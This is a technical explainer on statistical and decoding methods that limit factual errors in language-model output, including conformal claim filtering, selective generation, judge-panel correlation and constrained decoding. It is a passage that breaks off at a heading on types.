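Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They took 50 questions each from FActScore (requests for short biographies), NaturalQuestions (real Google queries) and MATH (competition problems). They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted claims they could not verify against the answer, but not subjective claims.

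The share of answers without a false claim rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore (although elsewhere in the paper the starting point is about 25%), from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions, and from 75% to 95% on MATH. The FActScore biographies lost the largest share of their claims, about half. A gain of about 15 percentage points removed about a quarter of the claims on NaturalQuestions and about a tenth on MATH. Mohri and Hashimoto also split each collection in half at random 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and measured the result on the other. The average stayed close to the target, as the theorem requires, but individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

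At the 80% target, the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and his supposed award nominations but kept the account of his career. The biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera lost every claim, and GPT-4 wrote instead that it was uncertain and suggested using a search engine.

The theorem covers the final prose only if the merging step neither adds nor removes a claim. GPT-4 did the merging under instructions to use only the facts provided, but there is no proof that it complied. A system can avoid this weakness by showing users the list of retained claims next to the prose. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a looser specification, under which 70% to 90% of the retained claims had to be true, depending on the collection, but it spared relatively little text from removal.

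### Steps that depend on one another

Removing a sentence often breaks a mathematical argument, though a biography can still make sense without one. But removal worked in one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, where GPT-4 had to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, with i the square root of −1. It incorrectly simplified i⁻²⁵ to i instead of −i and got 3i. The filter deleted the false step, leaving i + i⁻²⁵ + i for the reader to simplify.

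*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which filtering claims one at a time leaves a gap in the reasoning. A problem lists points on a straight line, two of them with unknown coordinates p and q, and asks for p + q. The model works out the slope of the line as −3/2, then also writes it as −9/(p − 2). It sets "these equal" and correctly finds that p is 8. Later it makes an arithmetic mistake and gets −16.5 for q, where the right value is −21.5. Filtering removes the mistake, but it also removes the step with the second expression for the slope. The remaining claims are all true, but the next step now equates two slopes when the reader has seen only one.

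Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, coherent factuality, which requires each claim to be deducible from the claims before it, the question and a body of accepted facts. They let the people who label the data decide what counts as deducible, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need explaining to a pupil.

To meet this standard, their system has GPT-4o draw a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each claim to the later claims that rely on it. Each claim also gets a risk score. The system first keeps the claims whose risk is at or below a threshold, then deletes any that rely, directly or indirectly, on a missing claim. In the slope problem, removing the second expression would also remove the step that equates the slopes and the result p = 8. An answer with ten claims has at most eleven versions, from the empty one to the complete one.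 For each calibration question, the developer finds the risk level at which an incoherent version first appears, and the same argument about ranks then gives the same lower bound.

The lower bound holds even if the graphs are wrong, because calibration depends on whether the retained text was actually coherent, and a bad graph that produces incoherent text leads to a stricter threshold. The upper bound needs good graphs, and so does a shortcut in the labelling. Judging every possible version of every answer takes a long time, so annotators can instead judge each claim on the assumption that everything it relies on in the graph is true. If the graph is missing an arrow, an incoherent version can then be counted as coherent. On MATH, Rubin-Toles and colleagues set thresholds with these quicker labels and checked the results against direct judgements of the filtered text, and the bounds held.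 On FELM, a set of verbal reasoning problems, they had no direct judgements to check against and saw some departure from the target.

On MATH, their method made 90% of outputs coherent and true while keeping close to 80% of the claims. When 85% of outputs met that stricter standard, it kept nearly 90% of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, which ignores dependencies between claims, missed its targets under the same standard. A cruder method, which assumes that each step relies on all the earlier ones, kept fewer claims at most targets.

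The clearest benefit came when Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to complete them. Without help, the model made errors on 28% of the problems. It made errors on 10% when it started from solutions filtered for coherence at a 95% target, and on 26% when it started from solutions filtered one claim at a time at the same target. The guarantee doesn't cover the completed solutions, because the model has added new claims.

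The method suits only some kinds of text. GPT-4o's graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained cycles, since a person's birthplace does not follow from their job. GPT-4o also struggled with long solutions. All of its first ten graphs for MATH met the formal requirements, compared with four of the first ten from Llama-3.1-70B.

### Stress tests with retrieved references

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing claims works in systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The tests used biographies from FActScore, problems from MATH and queries from NaturalQuestions. Each prompt came with a reference sufficient to answer it, which for a biography was the person's Wikipedia page, so a failed search could not cause an error.

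The open models in the study came from four families, Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss, and ranged from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano to split the answers into claims, merge the claims left after removal, and judge which claims were true. In several experiments it also wrote the original answers, while the open models scored the claims. The researchers checked a sample of its judgements against human ones.

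Chen and colleagues' main addition was a set of measures for usefulness. The theorem counts an empty output as correct, so a system that returns nothing for half of its questions and includes a false claim in a fifth of its other answers meets a 90% target. They therefore measured how many outputs kept at least one claim and how many of those were entirely true. They also measured whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, looking separately at cases where the unfiltered answer had been enough. In those cases, any shortfall comes from the filter rather than the model that wrote the answer.

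At strict targets, the filter left many outputs empty or too thin to be useful. Few of the true claims survived with any scoring function, even though the models were given the relevant reference. Larger scoring models did not reliably help. In the Qwen3 family, the version with 0.6 billion parameters preserved useful answers as well as the one with 32 billion. On the biographies, a small model trained to judge whether one text entails another matched or beat the language models' own confidence scores. Chen and colleagues report that it needs over 100 times less computation, although their estimates for a single pass of equal length imply about 30 times less than gpt-oss-20b.

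#### Calibration data from another model

A developer may want to reuse someone else's labelled examples to avoid the expense of making new ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds for small open models with the 50 hand-labelled examples per collection that Mohri and Hashimoto had made from GPT-4's answers. For comparison, they set other thresholds with the open model's own answers to 50 questions.

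With the GPT-4 examples, the share of entirely true outputs could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on MATH. Some entailment scorers still met their targets when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but only by discarding far more true claims. This apparent robustness did not consistently extend to answers from Llama-3.2-3B or SmolLM2-360M.

The failure does not contradict the theorem, because answers from two different models are not exchangeable. A threshold that removed GPT-4's false claims will let some of a small model's through if those tend to score higher. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of changing the model, because the prompts and labelling also differed. GPT-4 answered without a reference in its prompt, and people labelled its claims, whereas gpt-5-nano labelled the other claims. In practice, though, a developer who borrows calibration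 data is likely to change several things at once.

#### Injected falsehoods

In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones and left the calibration set unchanged. To make each replacement, they asked a model to alter a true claim into a plausible hallucination, then asked it whether it could have produced the altered version itself. If its answer was no, they generated another.

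The share of entirely true outputs fell sharply as the proportion of injected claims rose. Very high targets raised it again but removed most of the true claims. This test, too, deliberately breaks exchangeability, and few real systems would see half of their true claims suddenly become false. The result matters more as evidence that the scoring functions had trouble telling a well-made falsehood from a true claim, even with the reference available.

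One possible repair is to add false claims to the calibration set too. Chen and colleagues kept the injected share at 25% in the test answers for the biographies and tried 10%, 25% and 50% in the calibration set. The outputs still fell far short of the target at 10%, but met it at 25% and 50%, so a developer must know roughly how many falsehoods to expect, or overestimate. The repair also left many more answers empty, because the stricter thresholds that removed the injected claims also removed true claims with similar scores.

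Better calibration doesn't help when true and false claims have the same scores, because no threshold can separate them. If a quarter of all claims are false and the scores don't indicate which, a system that must keep errors to 10% of all questions can answer at most 40% of them (0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10), even if each answer contains only one claim.

### Choosing whole answers instead of cutting them

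Deleting claims can only shorten what the model has already written. The filter cannot produce a complete and correct solution that the model would have written on its next attempt. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) moves the calibration earlier. Its system leaves each answer intact and changes how likely it is to choose one answer over another.

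A separate model scores each claim from 0 to 1, given that the preceding claims are correct. The answer's score is the product of its claims' scores, so ten claims scored 0.95 each give about 0.60. The system accepts an answer only if its score reaches a threshold τ. In effect, it samples from the language model's distribution with low-scoring answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up, a distribution statisticians call a posterior. If the scores were perfectly calibrated at every step, setting τ to 1 − α would keep the error rate at or below α. Real scores are far from perfectly calibrated, so Emmenegger and colleagues set τ from labelled examples.

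For some questions, the model may hardly ever produce an answer that reaches the threshold, so the system needs a way to abstain that is always available. Emmenegger and colleagues mix the model's distribution with a fixed response, such as "I don't know", which always passes and gets a share β of the initial probability. They set β to 0.1 and drew 20 answers for each question, so each answer started with a share of 0.9/20, or 0.045.

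If four of the 20 answers reach the threshold, they have a combined probability of 4 × 0.045 = 0.18 before rescaling, and abstention has 0.10. After rescaling, the system abstains with probability 0.10/0.28, or about 36%, and gives each of the four answers with probability 16%. If one of the four contains a false claim, the risk for this question is also 16%. The system always abstains if no answer reaches the threshold, and abstains 10% of the time if all 20 do.

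Raising the threshold can temporarily increase the risk. Suppose that a slightly higher τ eliminates two of the correct answers but leaves the false one and one correct one. The risk is then 0.045/0.19, or about 24%. The proof needs a quantity that never rises with τ, so the procedure replaces the risk at each threshold by the highest risk found at that threshold or any stricter one. With H₁ to Hₙ for these values on the n calibration questions, the system uses the lowest τ for which

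(H₁ + … + Hₙ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for the new question. Its risk is unknown, so the procedure assumes the worst possible value. If the developer knew the actual value, they could choose a threshold that kept the average of all n + 1 values at or below α. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected risk at that threshold would also be at most α. Assuming the worst value can only make τ stricter, and a stricter τ cannot raise H, so the bound still holds. The rule also requires 1/(n + 1) to be no larger than α, so a 99.9% target again takes at least 999 calibration questions.

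#### Results against deletion

Emmenegger and colleagues compared their method with Mohri and Hashimoto's on 682 biography questions and 500 MATH problems. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers, GPT-4o scored the claims and GPT-5.4 labelled them. They split the data ten times, each time holding back 50 questions for testing and calibrating on the rest. With 20 answers to each of the 632 remaining biography questions, a single calibration set contains 12,640 biographies, far more than people could label by hand at reasonable cost.

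Both methods met their targets. Deletion removed claims across the whole set of answers, while the sampling method abstained on hard questions and gave full-length answers to easier ones. On MATH, deletion left very many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. The sampling method degraded less, and when it did answer, its solutions were more often complete at stricter targets. At low targets, its built-in abstentions put it at a disadvantage.

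Results on the biographies were mixed. At strict targets, GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated the biographies that the sampling method did produce as more complete and more helpful than those shortened by deletion. When the average included abstentions, however, it preferred the shortened biographies to no biography. The sampling method's non-empty outputs were also slightly less likely to be free of errors. The comparison used a simplified version of deletion that treated each sentence as a claim and did not rewrite what remained, so deletion may be able to do better. A reader who wants a few safe facts about an obscure athlete may reasonably prefer deletion, while a student who needs a complete proof will get more from the sampling method.

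The method still requires the new question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, and the 20 answers to it must come from the same model as the calibration answers. The method also cannot add knowledge the model lacks, so if the model never writes a correct biography of somebody, the only safe output is still an abstention.

#### The sampled approximation and the true posterior

Emmenegger and colleagues prove the error bound for a system that draws a fixed number of answers to the new question, discards those below the threshold, and uses the rescaled probabilities to choose among the remaining answers and abstention. The bound holds for any number of calibration questions that the rule allows, whether the system draws 20 answers or 20,000. This system only approximates the true posterior, which accounts for every answer the model could write. For the true posterior, they prove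 that the error rate is at most α in the limit as the number of answers per calibration question goes to infinity, but they give no bound for a fixed number such as 20.

The difference can be large on hard questions. Suppose only 1% of a model's answers to a question pass the threshold, and all of those are false. A batch of 20 answers contains no passing answer 82% of the time, in which case the sampled system abstains. With β at 0.01, it gives a false answer about 15% of the time overall. Sampling from the true posterior means drawing repeatedly until either a passing answer or an abstention comes up. With these numbers, the two are almost equally likely, so this method gives a false answer about 50% of the time. With β at 0.1, the rates are much closer, at about 6% for the sampled system and 8% for the true posterior.

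Emmenegger and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they calibrated with 20 answers per biography question but let the deployed system make up to 50 attempts. With β at 0.1 or 0.2, the system met its targets even when they counted every question that used all 50 attempts as a false answer. With very small values of β, it missed strict targets under that pessimistic count. When the system abstained after the 50th attempt, it met its targets for all values of β. A developer who wants the proven bound has to generate the same fixed batch of 20 answers for every user's question, even though the user receives only one.

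## Error rates over all questions, over answered questions and for one question

The same percentage can express four different guarantees, depending on which outputs it averages over. For example, if rare topics make up a tenth of the questions, a system can answer 90% correctly overall while getting 99% right on common topics and only 9% right on rare ones (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90).

| Guarantee | Error rate it bounds | What is random |
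|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(wrong) | The question, the output and the calibration set |
| Group | P(wrong, given that the question is in group g), for each listed g | The same, but only for questions within the group |
| Selective | P(wrong, given that the system answers) | The questions that the system chooses to answer |
| Per question | P(wrong, given that the question is x) | Only the decoder's sampling |

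An abstention never counts as wrong in this table.

### One threshold for every topic

Mohri and Hashimoto's method of deleting doubtful claims has a marginal guarantee and applies the same threshold to every question. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a single threshold with an 80% target on long answers to medical questions. After deletion, 84% of the answers with the lowest risk of false claims were entirely true, compared with 73% of those with the highest risk.

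Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, found wider gaps. They had Google's Gemma-3-12B write texts in eight categories and again set a target of 80%. The average over the categories was 80%, as the theorem requires, but 88% of the filtered texts about films were entirely true, compared with 65% of those about artworks. If a museum used this system only for artworks, about one in three of its texts would contain a false claim.

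### Guarantees within groups

The simplest fix is to calibrate each group separately. The developer sets one threshold from the medical examples, another from the legal examples, and so on. A new medical question is exchangeable with the medical examples, so the argument about ranks works within the group as it does for all questions together. The rule that assigns questions to groups may use the question and the model's answer, but not whether the answer is true.

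Every group needs its own judged examples. A 99% target requires at least 99 per group, so a developer who groups questions into 50 topics needs at least 4,950.

Separate thresholds also work only if the groups do not overlap. A question about leukaemia in a child belongs to medicine, to paediatrics and perhaps to rare diseases. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) handle overlapping groups in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* by computing the threshold as a weighted sum of features, which can include a yes/no indicator for each group. They fit the weights to the calibration examples, and their guarantee then holds within every listed group at once.

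They also let the promised level vary from question to question. If keeping a 90% promise would mean deleting almost everything, the system can keep more text and attach a lower probability, say 70%. Noh and colleagues object that high-stakes uses need a fixed limit. On a collection of biographies, they set the adaptive version to keep about as many claims as their own method did at a 90% target. The adaptive version kept 26% of the claims, and 72% of its outputs were entirely true, compared with 28% and 90% for their own method. A reader may still prefer a useful answer with an accurate "70%" beside it to an answer with hardly any text left.

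#### Combining the scores of three models

Noh and colleagues calibrate by group and try to discard fewer true claims. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 each estimate the probability that a claim is true, and the system takes a weighted average. It then keeps the most probable claims as long as the product of their probabilities stays at or above a threshold. PACT does much the same with tokens, but here the threshold depends on the group. A random draw sometimes adds one more claim, which brings the error rate closer to the target.

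With a 90% target on the medical answers, this method kept 50% of the claims. Cherian and colleagues' method, with its error rate fixed, kept 31%, and a single threshold kept 2%. In every medical group that Noh and colleagues checked, the share of entirely true outputs was within one percentage point of the target.

The comparison may understate how well the single threshold works. Mohri and Hashimoto kept about half the claims in their GPT-4 biographies at an 80% target, but the single threshold kept only 2% of the biographical claims in this comparison at the same target. On a third collection, ExpertQA, it left 91% of outputs entirely true, against a 95% target. The theorem rules out such a shortfall on average if the data are exchangeable, so this implementation probably differs from the published method.

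A group guarantee also no longer applies when the questions within a group change. Noh and colleagues deliberately calibrated on easier medical questions than the ones they tested on. In one group, the share of entirely true outputs fell to 65%, below the 80% target.

#### Thresholds that adapt to the question

Developers do not always know in advance which groups matter. Rubashevskii and colleagues use a small neural network to predict how strict the threshold should be for each question. Its input is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning. The system divides each claim's score by the prediction and calibrates a single threshold for the rescaled scores. The study used 30% of its 2,400 texts to train the network, 40% to calibrate the threshold and 30% to test the method.

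For Gemma, the share of entirely true outputs now ranged from 78% to 81% across the eight categories. The average distance from the 80% target fell from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9. Separate thresholds for each category gave a slightly smaller distance, 0.5 points, but they require someone to label the category of each new question.

Rubashevskii and colleagues prove only a marginal guarantee, which covers the average over all questions. It holds however badly the network predicts, so it doesn't cover any single category. The even results across eight categories are an experimental finding, and the network had seen all eight in training. A user who asks about another category can rely only on the overall average. With or without the network, the filter removed about 81% of Gemma's true claims.

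### Why the groups cannot shrink to a single question

A developer cannot extend the guarantee to each individual question by making the groups smaller and smaller. A distribution-free method, meaning one that assumes nothing about the data beyond random sampling, can meet its target for every individual question only by giving trivial outputs. The trivial output is an infinitely wide range if the method predicts a number, or an empty answer if it removes claims. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, and Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues in 2021 proved versions of this result.

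If a topic accounts for one question in a million, a calibration set of 1,000 questions has a 99.9% chance of containing none on that topic. Two hypothetical worlds could then differ only in whether the model's claims on the topic are all true or all false, with identical scores for those claims in both worlds.

In the world where the claims are false, a 90% guarantee for these questions requires the system to return nothing at least 90% of the time. The system has the same calibration data in both worlds 99.9% of the time, and then it cannot behave differently, so it must also return nothing at least 89.9% of the time in the world where every claim is true. The same argument applies to every topic this rare. Most detailed questions belong to such a topic, and the system would have to return nothing for those questions about nine times out of ten.

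Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker version. For example, the error rate might have to be at most 10% in every group that makes up at least 1% of questions, with nobody listing the groups in advance. The developer can achieve this by holding the overall error rate to 0.1%, because even if all the errors fell in one group, they would affect at most a tenth of it. This crude solution takes at least 999 calibration questions and would remove a great deal of text, but Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do much better.

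These results do not apply to a short list of groups that the developer names in advance, because each group can have its own examples. They also do not apply if someone judges outputs for the user's exact question, or if the developer assumes something about how the scores relate to the truth.

### Errors among the answers given

People who receive an answer want to know how often such answers are wrong, but many guarantees apply to the average error rate over all questions, including those on which the system abstained.

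Conformal abstention, which Yadkori and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024, limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer to at most α. The system samples several answers to a question, and the same language model judges which of them agree in meaning. The system uses the amount of agreement as a confidence score and abstains if the score is below a threshold, which it sets using judged examples. The usual proof of the limit works because a stricter threshold can only turn answers into abstentions. In their experiments, the error rate stayed within the chosen limits. On a dataset with long responses, the method abstained much less often than one that used the model's own probabilities as the score.

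This guarantee is still marginal. If α is 5%, a system that answers only a tenth of the questions can get half of its answers wrong and still meet the guarantee.

#### Selective generation

In *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Lee, Kim and colleagues bound the false discovery rate, which is the share of wrong answers among those the system does not withhold. They use textual entailment to compare each answer with a reference answer.

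In the version that uses human labels, people judge the answers to a set of calibration questions. The algorithm picks a threshold, counts the wrong answers that score above it, and computes an upper limit on the true error rate for answers above that threshold, as a tester would for a random sample. If the limit is within the target, the algorithm tries a looser threshold so that the system can answer more questions. Otherwise it tries a stricter one. Each trial halves the remaining range, so a set of 1,024 questions takes about ten trials. The algorithm has to divide the permitted chance of a misleading result among these trials.

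For example, if the developer accepts a 5% chance of being misled by the calibration set, each of the ten trials gets 0.5%. Suppose 300 answers pass a threshold and 15 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but its upper limit at 99.5% confidence is about 9%, so the threshold can be accepted for a 10% target but not for a 5% one.

This kind of guarantee has an advantage over Mohri and Hashimoto's, which holds only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With this kind, at most one calibration set in twenty leads to a threshold that misses the target. But the guarantee still averages over the questions the system answers, so good results on common topics can hide failures on rare ones.

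Human labels are expensive, so Lee and colleagues also offer a version that labels further answers automatically. It uses conformal prediction to limit how often the automatic labels are wrong, and the final bound accounts for those mistakes. In tests on GPT-3.5 and the open model Alpaca-7B, their algorithms met the desired error rates and answered about as many questions as the comparison methods.

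Jeong, Kim and Park extended selective generation to computer programs in 2025. Entailment is a poor test of code, so they run each generated program and compare its outputs with those of a correct reference program. The inputs come from fuzzing, in which a tool automatically produces many varied inputs. A generated program counts as correct if the outputs match. Their bound therefore covers only agreement on the inputs tested, and a program that fails only on 29 February can pass if no test uses that date.

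#### The share of false claims in one answer

A developer may instead want to limit the share of false claims among those that a filter keeps in a long answer. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues point out in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) that this share can rise when the filter's threshold gets stricter. Suppose an answer has four claims, and the only false one has the highest score. If the filter keeps all four, 25% of the claims are false. As the threshold gets stricter, the filter removes the true claims first, so the share rises to 33%, 50% and then 100%, before dropping to zero when the filter removes the false claim too.

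Conformal risk control, the general method behind bounds such as Yadkori's, requires an error that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Emmenegger and colleagues work around this by using each question's highest risk at the same or any stricter threshold, but this would count the four-claim answer as entirely false at every threshold that keeps any of its claims. Prinster and colleagues instead use the highest average risk over all calibration answers, so one bad answer matters less. They start from the safest threshold and loosen it only as long as the average stays within the limit. Their proof needs two new conditions, that the error changes smoothly with the threshold and that replacing one calibration example does not move the chosen threshold much. On medical questions, they report controlling the error rate more tightly and keeping more true claims than existing methods.

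### One question sampled many times

In chance-constrained inference, Mohandas fixes the question, so only the decoder's sampling is random. The system draws answers to the question one at a time, and a judge marks each of them as right or wrong. After n answers, the system knows the observed error rate and adds or subtracts a margin:

rₙ = √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) )

Here δ is the permitted chance of a wrong conclusion. If the observed rate plus the margin is at most the limit ε, the system classifies the question as feasible and gives the user the next answer it samples. If the observed rate minus the margin exceeds ε, it classifies the question as infeasible and abstains. It also abstains if it runs out of samples before reaching either conclusion. Mohandas intends the margin to hold for every n at once, which would allow the system to check after each sample and stop as soon as the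 result is clear.

With ε and δ both at 5%, the margin falls to 0.05 only after 1,222 samples, even if the judge finds no errors. A tester who fixes the number of samples in advance needs 59 error-free answers, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, also allow early stopping but can need fewer samples. For a 5% limit, a tester can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.99/0.95 after each right answer and by 0.01/0.05 after each wrong one, and certify the question when the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is 5% or more, the score does not grow on average, so it has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. A run without errors takes 73 samples, and each error adds about 39.

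#### The margin and the experiments

Mohandas attributes the margin to Howard and colleagues, but their published bound from 2021 has larger constants. Rescaled to outcomes of 0 and 1, it is

0.85 √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / n ),

which takes about 1,700 error-free samples to reach 0.05. Mohandas's smaller margin cannot be right for every error rate and every n. If the true error rate is exactly 50% and the sampling never ends, a refinement of the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the observed rate will stray outside the margin infinitely often. This flaw hardly matters near 5%. Both formulas allow for the variance of a 50% error rate, and results vary much less when errors are rare.

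The experiments used a limit of 40% rather than 5%, and at most 40 samples per question from Llama-3.3-70B, with an automatic judge. The system certified all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. With a 5% limit, it could not have certified any question within 40 samples. The reported sample counts do not match the printed formula. Easy questions took 9.3 samples on average, but the formula requires at least 17 even if every answer is right. Hard questions took 6.1 on average, but the formula requires at least seven.

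#### What certification adds to a judge

A system that has a correct judge gains little from this procedure. It judges more than a thousand answers and then gives the user a new, unjudged one, which may be wrong up to 5% of the time. It could instead return the first answer that the judge accepts. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, this takes 1.05 samples on average and never produces an error. In an appendix, Mohandas derives an optimal acceptance rule that does use the judge's verdict on each output.

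An imperfect judge doesn't change the comparison much. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time and the judge misses half of the errors but never rejects a right answer. The error rate measured by the judge is then 5%. A certified system gives users wrong answers 10% of the time, while a system that returns only the answers the judge accepts is wrong about 5% of the time.

Certification makes more sense when the judging happens in advance. A pharmacist could check 59 answers to a standard question about a dose before a chatbot starts answering that question thousands of times without supervision. (A chatbot that always sent one approved answer would be safer still.)

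### Several attempts and several judges

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026) also fix the question, but they use the judge to choose among repeated attempts. If each attempt is independently right with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of their tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B correctly found the seventh word of a sentence 33% of the time. At that rate, ten independent attempts would all fail about 2% of the time.

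The system still has to pick out a right answer. Suppose a judge accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. In the seventh-word task, 40% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If a majority of 17 further votes must confirm each accepted answer, and every vote is independent and as reliable as the first, 0.8% of the confirmed answers would be wrong.

Rautenberg and Schippkus tested these formulas with synthetic judges. For each vote, a program took the answer's true label and flipped it with probability 25%. The results matched the predictions, but the program made the votes independent, so the test could not show whether real judges' votes are independent.

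A real judge may miscount the words in the same way each time, and a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that every vote repeats. Starting each vote in a fresh conversation removes the influence of earlier votes but does not prevent mistakes the judge tends to repeat.

Panels of different models also share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

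Kohli converts the correlation between judges into a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, the panel has about 2.2 effective votes. Adding judges cannot raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. People disagree on many of the pairs, which could make shared errors more common, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. In a similar study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

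At Kohli's level of correlation, the 17 confirming votes in the seventh-word example would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent votes. The true error rate among confirmed answers could then be far above 0.8%.

### Certificates of information lift

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, certify when a model has written enough. They compare the probability of each token under the full model with its probability under a weakened version, such as the same model without the retrieved documents. The information lift is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. If the full model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and the weakened one gives it 0.1, the lift is ln 8, or about 2.1. Negative values count as zero, and large ones are capped. A sequential test related to Wald's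 adds up the lift token by token, and the system stops writing when the total is high enough.

The guarantee is that the system stops too early with probability at most δ. It depends on conservative running estimates of the lift's mean and variance. Shihab and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. With the plain estimates, 12.4% of stops came too early, which exceeded the 10% limit, but adding a safety margin reduced the rate to 8.3%.

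High lift shows that the extra information made the model more confident, but a retrieved document that wrongly named Sydney as the capital would also raise the lift of "Sydney". In the experiments, a stop counted as late enough if the sentence was complete and the answer matched the one the model would have reached if it had kept writing, so a wrong answer could pass if more writing would not have changed it.

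Shihab and colleagues state that they do not certify truth. Across their six collections, the share of high-lift answers that were wrong ranged from 13.2% on formal logic problems to 22.7% on legal questions. When they also required the system to finish its sentence and pass a simple verifier, such as a calculator for arithmetic, before stopping, the share fell from 18.5% to 10.9% on three of the collections combined. On GSM8K, a system that ignored lift and stopped as soon as it passed the verifier answered correctly 89.2% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the lift certificate alone, but it wrote about 40% more tokens.

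## Rules enforced while the text is generated

Conformal methods cut or select text that a model has already written, and they bound an average error rate. Constrained decoding applies a rule at every token, so the system can only finish an output that obeys the rule. This guarantee holds with certainty for every question and needs no calibration set, but it covers only properties that a program can check. Most of the research therefore concerns computer code, where compilers already check many such properties.

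### Masking tokens

A constrained decoder runs a second program, called a monitor, alongside the model. Writing one token takes four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. For each token, the monitor checks whether the text so far, with that token added, could still grow into a permitted output.
3. The decoder masks the tokens that fail, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero. It then rescales the others so that they add up to 1.
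4. The decoder picks one of the remaining tokens and appends it.

The stop token, which ends the output, passes only if the text already satisfies the rule.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a request for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written "1+2" and gives a probability of 0.5 to a plus sign, 0.2 to stopping, 0.2 to the digit 2 and 0.1 to the digit 1. The decoder rejects the plus sign and stopping because either would fix 2, an even number, as part of the sum. It keeps both digits because they can still lead to permitted sums, such as 1+221 or 1+21, and rescaling raises their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33.

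Checking the whole vocabulary takes time, so many systems draw a token first, check only that one, and draw again if it fails. Both methods preserve the relative probabilities of the valid tokens. ChopChop, a system built by Nagy and colleagues, adds between tens of milliseconds and a couple of hundred per token. On the same hardware, CodeLlama-13B takes 81 milliseconds to produce a token without constraints.

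### Completable text

The rule is a condition Φ on finished texts. Nagy and colleagues call an unfinished text ω completable if some continuation ω′ makes the whole text satisfy the rule:

completable(ω, Φ) = there is an ω′ such that Φ(ωω′).

A monitor is sound if it accepts only completable texts, and complete if it accepts all of them. For the decoder as a whole, soundness and completeness have their usual meanings, with the rule Φ as the specification.

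A decoder is sound if it checks Φ correctly on each finished text before returning it, even if its monitor is unsound. A developer can therefore get the same guarantee without a monitor by generating whole texts and discarding those that fail the check. A sound monitor saves computation by stopping generation at the first token that makes Φ impossible to satisfy, instead of finishing the text first.

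Completeness depends on the monitor. If a monitor rejects a partial text that could still become a permitted output, the decoder loses every permitted output that begins with that text, and no later check can recover them. Nagy and colleagues prove that a complete monitor avoids this loss under two common sampling methods, which draw each token from a shortlist of the most probable ones. The constrained decoder then returns each permitted output at least as often as the unconstrained decoder would.

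### From grammar to the meaning of a program

The simplest rules concern form. A context-free grammar defines a language by listing the ways its phrases can be built. For example, a sum is either a number or a sum followed by a plus sign and a number. Monitors for such grammars can be both sound and complete. A grammar can guarantee that an answer is a well-formed database record, but not that the record is true. A record that gives Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia can still be well formed.

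Grammars can also permit more than their designers expect. In a small programming language that Nagy and colleagues used for tests, a function call can be written as the function's name followed by its arguments. When CodeLlama-7B ignored an instruction to write only code and began "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", the grammar accepted the sentence as a series of function calls.

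#### Types

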